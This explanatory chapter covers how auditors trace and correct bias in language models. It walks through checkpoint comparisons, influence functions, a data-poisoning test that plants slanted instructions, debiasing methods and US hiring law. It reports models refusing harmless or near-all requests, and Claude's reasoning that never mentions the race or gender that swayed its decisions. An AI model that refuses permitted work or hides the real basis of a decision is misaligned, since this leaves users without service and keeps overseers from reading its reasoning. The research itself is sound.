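A language model's training text has no column of managers' ratings for an auditor to check. Nobody labelled the text, so relabelling a sample wouldn't help. There is also too much of it to read. OLMo 7B, a small language model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from 2.46 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), which would take one person about 14,000 years to read nonstop at 250 words a minute. Later stages of training add more data. Since outputs alone can't identify a cause, the auditor needs some way to examine the training itself.

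Auditors have tried comparing copies of a model saved at different points in training, searching the training text, and estimating mathematically which examples affected an output. These methods all require access that companies rarely give to their commercial models, so most of the evidence comes from open models such as the OLMo family, whose makers publish the training data and intermediate copies.

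### Comparing checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model that its developer saves during training. An auditor who gives the same test to the checkpoints before and after a stage can see what that stage changed.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints with pairs of sentences. In one pair, the first sentence describes Italy as full of lazy people, and the second replaces "lazy" with "diligent". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped version a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score rose most sharply during the first 6.82% of pretraining, while the model was acquiring basic language skills. It then changed little through instruction tuning and preference training.

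To test whether later training had replaced the stereotyped associations, Yahia and colleagues disrupted the model's usual preference by adding random noise to its internal representation of the word "Italy". They then restored the original signal at one point in the network and measured how much of the preference came back. A signal copied from the pretrained model restored the tuned model's preference about as well as the tuned model's own signal did. This held in three model families, so later training seems to have left the associations largely in place. The strength of the preferences shifted a little. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

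Users see the text a model writes, however, not the probabilities it gives to ready-made sentences. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B write 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the worker's gender. A second model then judged whether each character was a man or a woman. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after instruction tuning, 2.77 times as high after preference training, and 3.14 times as high after a final stage of training on tasks that a program can grade. If half of the pretrained model's characters had been women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that share to 76%.

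The differences between occupations remained. The odds that a secretary was a woman were 8.21 times the odds for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were only 0.006 times those for an artist. Later training can therefore change how often women appear without removing the stereotype about which jobs they do. This would reconcile the result with that of Yahia and colleagues.

The first of the three increases is less certain than it looks because it mixes the effect of training with the effect of a change in prompt. The first checkpoint was a pretrained model, which continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the opening of a first-person description to complete. They asked the later checkpoints for a story. Those checkpoints shared a prompt, but the margins of error on their odds overlap widely.

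Even a clean comparison of training stages shows only which stage introduced a skew, and stages with the same name can use very different data. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traces a tendency to favour harmless options, which isn't a group disparity, through two versions of OLMo. The tendency jumped at preference training in the Instruct version but stayed near its starting level in the Think version, which went through the same sequence of stages. The Instruct version's preference data ranked chat replies, while the Think version's contrasted strong and weak reasoning on reasoning tasks. The difference therefore probably came from what the data rewarded, which the auditor could see only because the developer had described both datasets.

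Some biases barely show before fine-tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines models that change their answers in response to a hint, for example to agree with the user. Pretrained models almost never did this, but they had a faint internal trace of the tendency, which later training made three to five times as strong. The paper also notes that a pretrained model may not be a clean starting point. The developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier, already tuned models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, so habits from fine-tuning could have entered during pretraining.

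### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Experimenters can separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning more firmly by recombining the two stages. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They ran each combination with three random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training. They measured 32 cognitive biases, mostly errors of judgement such as anchoring on an irrelevant figure, but also stereotyping.

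Models that shared a pretrained model had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping the models by pretrained model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Even 0.104 is a weak grouping. The two pretrained models also differ in architecture, so their training text may not be the cause. A similar pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned, so the result is less likely to be a fluke.

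Belief bias, one of the 32 biases, is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. It shows why asking which stage a bias came from can be misleading. On one measure, both pretrained models scored close to zero, so an auditor who tested only those models would have found little sign of the bias. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most of the resulting models kept the direction associated with their pretrained model. The bias emerged after fine-tuning, but the pretrained model largely determined its direction.

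Changing the preference data may not remove an association either. *Aligning to What?* (2025) describes preference training on several datasets, including one translated into African American English in the hope that exposure to the dialect would reduce bias. The measured biases mostly remained.

### Searching the training text

If a bias dates from pretraining, the next step is to look for it in the training text. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched for 220 occupations in Dolma, the collection of about three trillion tokens used to train the first OLMo models. They sampled 100,000 documents for each occupation and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned it. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than male words. They then had three versions of OLMo 7B write more than three million short texts about the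 same occupations.

The table shows how far each source was from an even split between men and women. A value of 0.25 means a split of 75% to 25%, in either direction.

| Occupations | Dolma | Pretrained model | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
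| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| All occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The pretrained model exaggerated the imbalance in its training text. Later training almost removed the imbalance in computing but created one in healthcare support, where the text had been nearly even. The matching averages of 0.25 for Dolma and the final model are misleading because Dolma under-represents women and the final model over-represents them in most occupations.

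Thaler and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the data from later training stages. The instruction data associated occupations with men 61% of the time, which is less lopsided than Dolma. In the preference data, the imbalance towards men was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Preference training rewards whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, so it could push a model past an even split and towards women, even though both sets of answers favour men. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by training a model on balanced data.

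Gadhia and colleagues tried the same kind of explanation for OLMo 3, but it did not account for why the odds of a female character more than doubled. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male words in the instruction data, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men.

Yahia and colleagues used a more refined count, pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

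PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) × p(b) ) ]

Suppose "nurse" appears in 1% of passages and "she" in 10%. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.1% of passages. If they actually appear together in 0.3%, that is three times the expected rate, so the PMI is positive. For each pair of test sentences, the researchers compared the PMI of the stereotyped wording with that of the alternative. When the text favoured the stereotyped wording more strongly, the model's preference for it also tended to be stronger, even after allowing for how common the words were. This correlation was absent before training and consistently present from step 2,000 onwards.

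This timing fits the idea that models pick up stereotypes from patterns of words, but it doesn't show which passages the stereotypes came from. A search finds only the wording the auditor thought of, and the model may have learned the same association from other text. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) showed this for facts in *Under the Influence*. They trained a small model on English Wikipedia and found that it had learned roughly 660 of the facts they tested, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They then trained a second model without the sentences that mentioned both halves of any of these facts, and without many that mentioned only one half. The second model still learned roughly 400 of the facts the first had learned. Some relevant sentences probably escaped the filter, but an auditor who attributed a fact to the sentences that matched it would often have been wrong.

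Showing that a source caused a bias requires training a model without that source. Yahia and colleagues could test whole sources this way because another team had released 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both of their tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. Keeping only the top 10% of documents ranked by a quality filter raised the overall bias score on one test by 3.70 points for one text collection and lowered it by 1.85 points for another.

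Even these effects may be partly due to chance. Yahia and colleagues compared ten smaller models trained on identical data with different random seeds. Overall scores on the same test varied by 3.94 points, and scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points. A developer who removed Reddit from the training data and saw a small improvement would have to repeat the training several times to be confident that the removal caused it.

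### How influence functions work

Training data attribution estimates how each training example affects a model. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but this takes one training run per example. Influence functions estimate the result of that retraining from a single trained model.

The loss, L, measures how wrong the model is about an example. Its gradient, ∇L, is a list showing how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters, θ, increased slightly. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the total training loss, meaning how its gradient changes as the parameters move. At the end of ideal training, the total loss is at a minimum, so its gradient is zero. If one training example now gets a little extra weight, ε, the minimum moves until the pull of that example balances the curvature:

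H × (change in θ) + ε ∇L(train) ≈ 0

Solving for the change in θ gives −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(train). To find the effect on a test example, multiply this change by the test example's own gradient. Per unit of extra weight, the result is

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

The ᵀ means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the products. A positive influence means more weight on the training example would raise the test loss, so removing the example should lower it. Some researchers leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning.

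Suppose a model has one parameter, the score θ that it gives to everyone in group B. It has two training examples, a rating of 2 from a harsh manager and a rating of 6 from another manager. If the loss is ½(θ − rating)², training sets θ to 4. The gradients are 4 − 2 = 2 for the harsh rating and 4 − 6 = −2 for the other. Each example contributes 1 to the curvature, so H is 2. An independent rater gives a new applicant from group B an 8. The test gradient is 4 − 8 = −4, and the test loss is ½(4 − 8)² = 8.

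influence of the harsh rating = −(−4) × ½ × 2 = 4

influence of the other rating = −(−4) × ½ × (−2) = −4

The formula correctly identifies the harsh rating as the harmful one. It predicts that removing this rating would reduce the test loss by 4, from 8 to 4. Retraining without it would actually give a score of 6 and reduce the loss by 6, from 8 to 2.

One reason for the shortfall is that H still includes the curvature of the example being removed. Without it, H would be 1, and the formula for the change in θ would give the correct new score of 6. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) propose making this adjustment for each example. They tested it on simple image, text and audio classifiers by removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. Ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effect, especially when the model had many parameters relative to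 its examples. The adjusted version came close to the results of retraining.

An auditor can replace the test loss with a measure of bias, such as the difference between the model's losses on the "lazy" and "diligent" sentences. The calculation then ranks training examples by how much they shifted the model toward the stereotyped version.

### Approximations for large models

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three methods that avoid computing it in full. GradSim leaves out the Hessian and measures how similar two gradients are. In the example of the two ratings, it would give influences of 8 and −8, which have the right signs but the wrong sizes. With many parameters, leaving out the Hessian can also change the ranking. TrackStar compresses the gradients and estimates the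 curvature from how they vary together. K-FAC approximates the curvature one layer at a time using products of much smaller matrices, and is in principle the closest of the three to the true curvature.

The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum, where the loss rises in every direction. Developers usually stop training neural networks before that point, when the loss can still fall in some directions. An influence score for a language model approximates a formula whose assumptions don't hold, so only experiments can show whether the score is useful.

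### Testing the scores

Researchers can test a tracing method by planting biased examples in the training data and checking whether the method finds them. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) added 50 instructions with subtly negative replies about Joe Biden to LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions, and did the same for abortion. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the modified data. Negative answers to test questions rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion, so the planted examples had biased the model.

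The same example can get a high influence score in one training run and a low one in the next. Panda and colleagues therefore measure influence with a statistical test. At 100 points during training, their method, f-INE, compares the test question's gradient with those of batches that include the suspect example and batches that don't. Influence is greater when the two sets of results are easier to tell apart. An older method, LESS, only averages the similarities between gradients, so it can miss an example that matters at just a few points in training. LESS gave a planted story about Biden's childhood a score of 0.04, while f-INE gave it 2.64.

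For Biden, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the planted instructions, compared with 44% for LESS. Someone reading that top 20% would check a little over 200 examples, find about 30 planted ones, and miss up to 20. A plain search for "Biden" might have done better, since the planted instructions were about a named person, but Panda and colleagues compared f-INE only with LESS and with chance. Attribution would be most useful when there is no such keyword to search for, as may be the case with bias against a group of applicants.

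Sindlinger and colleagues compared influence functions with a text search. They removed every sentence with a particular grammatical feature, trained a second model on the rest, and kept the test questions that only the first model got right. This confirmed that the removed sentences mattered for those questions. They then checked how many of the ten training sentences that influence functions scored highest had the feature. The share reached 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars". It was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for words like "himself", where the text search found the right sentences every time.

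The other high-scoring sentences weren't all mistakes. "The boy hurt his knee" might well help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". But for facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France. An auditor looking for the source of a stereotype about nurses could similarly get a list of sentences that merely mention nurses. Sindlinger and colleagues used small models and trained each only once, so the percentages may not apply to larger models.

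The choice of method can also determine the answer. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods came from families based on gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model's measure of similarity in meaning, or shared words. Rankings from different families had little in common. The researchers also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family, compared with 50% for guessing. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports a desired claim. An auditor should therefore name the method before seeing the results, and suspect a training example more strongly if methods from different families agree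 on it.

### Acting on influential examples

If the influence scores are right, removing the highest-scoring examples should change the model's behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no known answer. They ranked the instruction data by influence, selected 2.5% of it, and retrained each model after deleting those examples or doubling their weight. The effects were weak, inconsistent and sometimes in the wrong direction, and they weren't reliably larger than the effects of changing random examples.

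Rewriting the replies worked much better. When Luo and colleagues kept the instructions but replaced the replies with refusals to answer, the models abstained more. Replies that encouraged answering made them abstain less. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples, so influence scores can help a developer decide where to intervene. But the rewritten replies also teach the model something new, so their effect doesn't prove that the original replies caused the behaviour. The same contrast appeared for refusals on safety grounds. It is an open question whether it would appear for a group disparity, since a bias may be spread over far more text than a habit of declining to answer.

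### What a provenance record would add

An auditor who has a model's weights and training text but no provenance record can still use attribution to identify training examples that may have contributed to the skew. To show that an example is a cause, the auditor has to change or remove it, retrain several times, and find that the disparity shrinks by more than it varies between seeds. With only an influence score or a matching passage, the auditor should describe the example as related to the output.

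A provenance record makes it easier to choose which training data to remove. A single example usually has an effect too small to separate from the randomness of training, but all the text from one website, or all the replies from one contractor, may have a measurable effect. Auditors often can't tell from the text alone who wrote a reply, whether a model generated it, or which filter it passed. If a record shows that an earlier model wrote part of the pretraining text, for example, the auditor knows to test that model for the same bias.

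None of this helps the screening company if it buys access to a commercial model and can't see the weights or the data. It has more options if it fine-tunes an open model on its own managers' ratings. It could run the correspondence experiment before and after fine-tuning to see whether the ratings introduced a preference for group A's names. If they did, and the company had recorded which of its 20 managers gave each rating, it could fine-tune again, leaving out one manager's ratings at a time. That would take 20 short training runs, plus some repeats with different seeds, and wouldn't require influence functions.

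## Choosing and applying a correction

A correction is a change to a system's data, model, thresholds or use that is intended to reduce a measured disparity. If the screening company trains its own model, it can change the labels, the weight of each example, the objective or the cutoff. If it rents a language model over the internet, it can usually change only the instructions, the applications it sends and what its staff do with the answers. The right choice also depends on the cause of the disparity.

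### New labels or a new target

If managers underrated group B, the direct remedy is to replace their ratings and retrain the model. In the earlier example, 200 of group B's 500 people would do the job well, but managers gave good ratings to only 140 and missed 60 who had studied abroad. Once new raters correct those 60 labels, a retrained model can pass all 200, or 40%, the same rate as group A. The company needs independent evidence of how people performed and raters to judge it. It should review people from both groups, because rechecking only group B's low ratings could only raise that group's rate, whether or not the managers had been unfair.

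If the target was badly chosen, the model should predict a different outcome, as when the maker of the health software tried combining cost with health. The company needs records of the new outcome for the same people, and the new target may be skewed too. For example, if the model predicts first-year sales instead of whether someone stays two years in the post, group B's sales may be low because managers gave its members the poorer territories.

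### Reweighting the data

A company that can't get better labels can change how much each existing one counts. Suppose it treats the year's 1,500 decisions as training labels, with "selected" as the favourable one. For each combination of group and label, the weight is

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The weight for each combination of group and label is the share of examples it would have if group and label were unrelated, divided by its actual share. Group B makes up a third of applicants, and 36% of all applicants were selected, so selected applicants from group B would make up 12% of the data if selection were unrelated to group. They make up 9.33%, so each gets a weight of 1.286.

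| | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, selected | 400 | 0.900 | 360 |
| Group A, not selected | 600 | 1.067 | 640 |
| Group B, selected | 140 | 1.286 | 180 |
| Group B, not selected | 360 | 0.889 | 320 |

Both groups now have a weighted selection rate of 36%. The company must know the group of everyone in the training data and retrain the model, but it doesn't need to know the group of new applicants.

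To see who benefits, suppose the model can tell the groups apart and passes anyone with a better than even chance of a favourable label. If a share q of group B's applicants with a certain background had favourable labels, their weighted share is

1.286q / (1.286q + 0.889(1 − q))

This exceeds one half when q is above 41%. For group A, the threshold is 54%. Reweighting therefore acts much like lowering the threshold for group B and raising it for group A, and it helps people whose chances were already close to even. It doesn't help the people who had studied abroad, because the managers rated all of them unsuitable. Their q is zero, and multiplying it by a weight leaves it at zero. Reweighting makes the 60 wrong labels count slightly less but doesn't correct them.

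Reweighting also becomes unstable when a group has few favourable examples. If the company had selected only 10 people from group B, each would get a weight of nearly 14, and what the model learned about good applicants from that group would depend on the habits of those 10 people.

### A penalty in the objective

Developers can also make the disparity part of what the model minimises during training:

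total loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. The developer chooses the model with the lowest total, which is the error rate plus λ times the gap. Suppose three models have error rates of 12%, 13% and 17%, and gaps of 12, 5 and 0 percentage points. With λ at zero, the first model has the lowest total. With λ at 0.2, the totals are 14.4, 14 and 17, so the developer chooses the second. With λ at 1, they are 24, 18 and 17, so the developer chooses the third. A constraint is stricter because it rules out any model whose gap exceeds a limit, however accurate the model is.

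This requires group labels for the training data, control of the training code and a new training run. The gap may reopen among new applicants, particularly if the training data contained few people from one group. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it made, but auditors found adverse impact in dozens of positions. The penalty also depends on the quality of the outcome labels. Measured against the managers' ratings, the screening company's model has a true positive rate of 100% in both groups, so a penalty on the difference would be zero from the start and training would change nothing.

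### Separate thresholds and US employment law

Thresholds are quicker to change than models. Suppose the company passes everyone who scores at least 60 out of 100. In group A, 40 people scored 60 or 61, and in group B, 40 people scored between 57 and 59. If the company raises the cutoff to 62 for group A and lowers it to 57 for group B, it passes 360 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 180 of the 500 in group B. Both rates are 36%, and the total is still 540. The company can do this without access to the model's workings, but it has to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision.

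The result can be poor if the labels were wrong. A model that copied the managers' ratings exactly could not distinguish the 60 underrated people from the 300 in group B who really were unsuitable, so only about 7 of the 40 extra people who pass would be underrated. To make room for those 40, the company would reject 40 suitable people from group A.

Section 703(l) of the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* bars US employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban ended a debate about a federal aptitude test. The US Employment Service, which referred job seekers to employers, had ranked test-takers against others of their own race, so a Black applicant who scored higher than 70% of Black test-takers received the same rank as a White applicant who scored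 higher than 70% of White test-takers. Minority applicants had substantially lower average scores, and a committee of the National Academies recommended that score adjustments continue to play a role. Congress banned them in 1991, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995).

The same section of the law also governs disparate impact claims. An employer can defend a test by showing that it is job-related and necessary, but can still lose by refusing a suitable alternative. It is therefore safer for an employer to respond to a disparity by improving the test for everyone, for instance by choosing a better target or dropping an input that doesn't predict performance. The legality of reweighting is less certain. The ban covers scores, cutoffs and results and doesn't mention model training, but another clause forbids any employment practice in which race or sex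 was a motivating factor. Law360 reported that the EEOC plans to withdraw its hiring guidelines, but this would not lift the ban on score adjustments, because Congress wrote it into the statute.

### Editing a language model

To correct a language model directly, a developer needs its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers often judge the result with StereoSet, a benchmark that compares stereotyped, opposite and meaningless versions of a text. *BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", where the blank can be "soft" (stereotyped), "determined" (opposite) or "fish" (meaningless). The stereotype score works like the bias score that Yahia and colleagues used, with 50% as neutral. The language score is the share of items for which the model rates a meaningful version as more likely than the meaningless one, so it falls if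 a correction damages the model's command of language.

BiasEdit, the method Xu and colleagues developed, trains small "editor" networks to calculate changes to a few of the model's layers. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

loss = KL(stereotyped, opposite) + KL(opposite, stereotyped) + λ × KL(meaningless before, meaningless after)

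The first two terms push the model to treat "soft" and "determined" alike. The third discourages it from changing how it treats "fish". Training the gender editors for a 7-billion-parameter model took about five hours, far less than full retraining.

In Llama3-8B, BiasEdit reduced the stereotype score for gender from 72.3% to 49.2%. The language score also fell, from 95.8% to 82.4%, which means the meaningless version scored higher in about 18% of comparisons instead of 4%. This is a large loss, although Xu and colleagues describe the harm to language ability as little or none. Accuracy on one reading test fell from 70% to 65%, while scores on two other tests changed less. Xu and colleagues tested bias only on single sentences and acknowledge that chat models need tests on longer text.

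### Fine-tuning and unlearning

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares BiasEdit with fine-tuning on anti-stereotyped sentences and with the paper's own method, BiasUnlearn. The table gives StereoSet results for all bias types combined.

| | Llama3-8B, stereotype score | Llama3-8B, change in language score | Mistral-7B, stereotype score | Mistral-7B, change in language score |
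|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.7 | | 65.2 | |
| Fine-tuning | 55.2 | +4.3 | 47.6 | +1.7 |
| BiasEdit | 45.2 | −26.1 | 45.9 | −13.6 |
| BiasUnlearn | 51.7 | −0.4 | 49.9 | −1.4 |

The higher language scores after fine-tuning may only mean that the model had adapted to this kind of sentence. On a separate benchmark, the fine-tuned Llama3-8B had a gender score of 40%, which means it favoured the anti-stereotyped sentences. BiasUnlearn scored 49.6% on the same test.

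Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if its developer had never used certain training examples, the forget set. Retraining without them would be the surest way, but it costs too much for a large model. The simplest shortcut is to run training in reverse, making the forget set less and less probable, but nothing stops this process before it ruins the model. Liu and colleagues use a forgetting loss that levels off. It simplifies to

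forgetting loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

Here r is the new model's probability for a forget-set sentence divided by the original model's, and β is a setting. With β at 1, the loss starts at 1.39, falls to 0.81 when the probability has halved, and reaches 0.19 when the probability is a tenth of the original. After that the loss can fall only a little further, so its effect on the model fades.

BiasUnlearn also trains the model on a retain set of anti-stereotyped sentences and penalises changes to its predictions on unrelated text. When Liu and colleagues left out the retain set, GPT-2 Large's language score was 58% instead of 93%. If the stereotype score for one type of bias drops below 50% during training, the program reverses the direction of the correction by swapping the forget and retain sets for that type.

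The forget set in this experiment consisted of benchmark sentences, not the passages from which the models had learned their stereotypes. BiasUnlearn is therefore closer to fine-tuning against a behaviour than to removing the effect of particular data. A developer who wants to remove the influence of one contractor's replies must first know which replies that contractor wrote. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) warns that traces may remain even then, and that the result should not be treated as equivalent to a model never trained on the data.

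Repeated unlearning can also make a model less useful. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, calculates that losing 3% of a model's usefulness per round could reduce it by up to 45% after 20 rounds. If the screening company had fine-tuned a model on ratings from 20 managers and wanted to discard several managers' ratings, it would do better to fine-tune the original model again without those ratings.

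Fine-tuning can also teach a model to check its own reasoning. *Self-Debias* (2026) reports that this approach raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 1,000 BBQ questions from 91.1% to 97.4%. The number of wrong answers with stereotyped reasoning fell from 26 to 6, mostly because the model gave fewer wrong answers. The share of wrong answers with such reasoning fell only from 29.2% to 23.1%. This benchmark result doesn't show that the model would treat job applicants more equally.

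### When fixing one bias worsens another

A correction for gender can change how a model handles religion. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four corrections to ten models, aimed each at one of four types of bias, and measured all four types afterwards. They judged the results by a combined score that rewards both neutrality and good language:

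combined score = language score × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

S is the stereotype score. A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 90 × 40/50, or 72. If a correction brings the stereotype score to 50 but the language score falls to 70, the combined score is 70, so the model is slightly worse overall.

The combined score for the intended type of bias improved significantly in 20.6% of the 160 experiments. The score for the other types worsened significantly in 31.5% of 480 measurements. Some of the side effects on religious bias may be noise, because the benchmark has only 78 items about religion, so a single changed answer moves the score by more than a point.

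Chand and colleagues also counted how often the stereotype score for the intended type of bias fell at all. It fell in 72.5% of runs with BiasEdit, 45% with instructions, 42.5% with a method that removes a group-related signal from several layers, and 35% with a version that does so in one layer. A correction that changed the score at random would lower it about half the time, and only BiasEdit did clearly better than that. Its effects also varied most, and in one run the model lost more than 20% of its language score. All ten models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the harm was generally greater in the smaller ones.

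### Removing a group direction

The weak results for removing internal signals don't settle the matter for hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had much more success with a gentler version in larger models. As a model reads, each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers, its activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about White people and for otherwise similar texts about Black people. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, that represents race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. While the model reads an application, a program changes each list of activations, v, to

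v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The term v·u measures how far the activations lie along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If those averages are 3 and 7, b is 5, and applications that measure 6.5 and 3.5 both move to 5. Everything unrelated to that direction stays the same. Setting the measurement to zero would be simpler, but in early tests this left some models unable to give valid answers, perhaps because zero was far from any value they normally produced.

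This correction needs the model's weights and a way to intervene in its calculations, but no retraining. Karvonen and Marks tested it on four open models, using real CVs and realistic descriptions of employers. Before the correction, the racial gap in interview rates reached 11 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B. Afterward, race and gender gaps were always below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. In settings with no bias to remove, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

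The directions came from invented texts that named or signalled the group, but removing them also worked when the only clue was membership in an alumni group at a historically Black or mainly White university. This makes removing them more useful than hiding names, which would leave the university visible. But if a model marks down career breaks for everyone, whatever gender it infers, removing the gender direction won't help the women who took them. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with White candidates and men with women, and their prompts generally lacked detailed job descriptions.

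### Instructions and hidden names

Anyone who uses a language model can add an instruction not to discriminate. This takes almost no effort and needs neither group data nor access to the weights, but the evidence that it works is poor. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, measured how much more often four models linked each of 40 occupations with a man than with a woman. They compared the models' raw probabilities with their answers to ordinary prompts, and the correlation was at least 0.94. The same occupations kept the same skew, but its size could change. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22 points to 10 with a simple multiple-choice prompt. The researchers then tried several prompts designed to reduce bias, and none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

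As noted earlier, such instructions can stop working once a prompt includes realistic context. Karvonen and Marks tried four, from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles. With plain prompts, the average racial gap was close to zero. They then added Meta's name, location and description of its culture. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in favour of Black candidates when they had to answer yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For that last test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with an older Claude model, because it rejected almost everyone.)

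Reading the models' reasoning didn't expose the problem. For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, compared telling models to ignore gender with hiding the candidate's name. Five models scored 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. Female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models, in Japanese, to ignore names and gender and not to infer one from the other reduced the gap by only 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The study tested only one wording, so a different instruction might work better.

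Replacing the name with a placeholder removed 0.135 of a 0.139-point effect in the combined analysis. This was to be expected, because the male and female versions differed only in the name, so without it the two prompts were identical and any remaining difference was noise. Real applications contain other clues, and hiding names hardly changed the impact ratios for the Texas teachers. Hiding names can also cause new failures, such as GPT-4o's refusal of 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder.

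### Changing what people do

An employer can also leave the model unchanged and change how people use it. Recruiters could read every application from either group that scores within five points of the cutoff, without seeing the score or the name. This needs no access to the model and no retraining. It suits cases where applications from group B contain too little information, because a recruiter can phone applicants to ask for details that the model can only infer.

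Human review works only if the reviewers know something the model doesn't and are willing to overrule it. In the hospital programme, doctors could see patients' records but corrected little of the racial disparity. If the screening company's reviewers are the managers who underrated group B, they may reject the same people again. Reviewing only borderline applications also misses anyone the model scored very low. The company could send reviewers a random sample of low scorers too, and record each override with a reason, so an auditor could check whether reviewers treated the groups differently.

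If an employer has no control over its vendor's model, the most effective change may be to stop using the model's score for a particular job. The employer can do this immediately, but must then audit whatever replaces the score.

### Overcorrection

A correction can reverse a disparity instead of removing it, or change outputs that had nothing wrong with them. In the best-known case, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to create pictures of people in February 2024, about three weeks after launching it. Users had asked for German soldiers from 1943 and received pictures that included Black and Asian people in uniform. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than intended and refused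 some harmless requests. Showing a range of people was reasonable for a request such as "a doctor", which leaves race open, but the tuning did not distinguish such requests from ones where the historical setting determined who should appear.

Overcorrection can be less visible in hiring results. In tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 favoured White names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.6 percentage points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear preference. On gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, while Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected and later improved their methods. A Knowledge at Wharton article about the Texas teaching applications also cautions against treating higher scores for women and minority applicants as a fairness fix.

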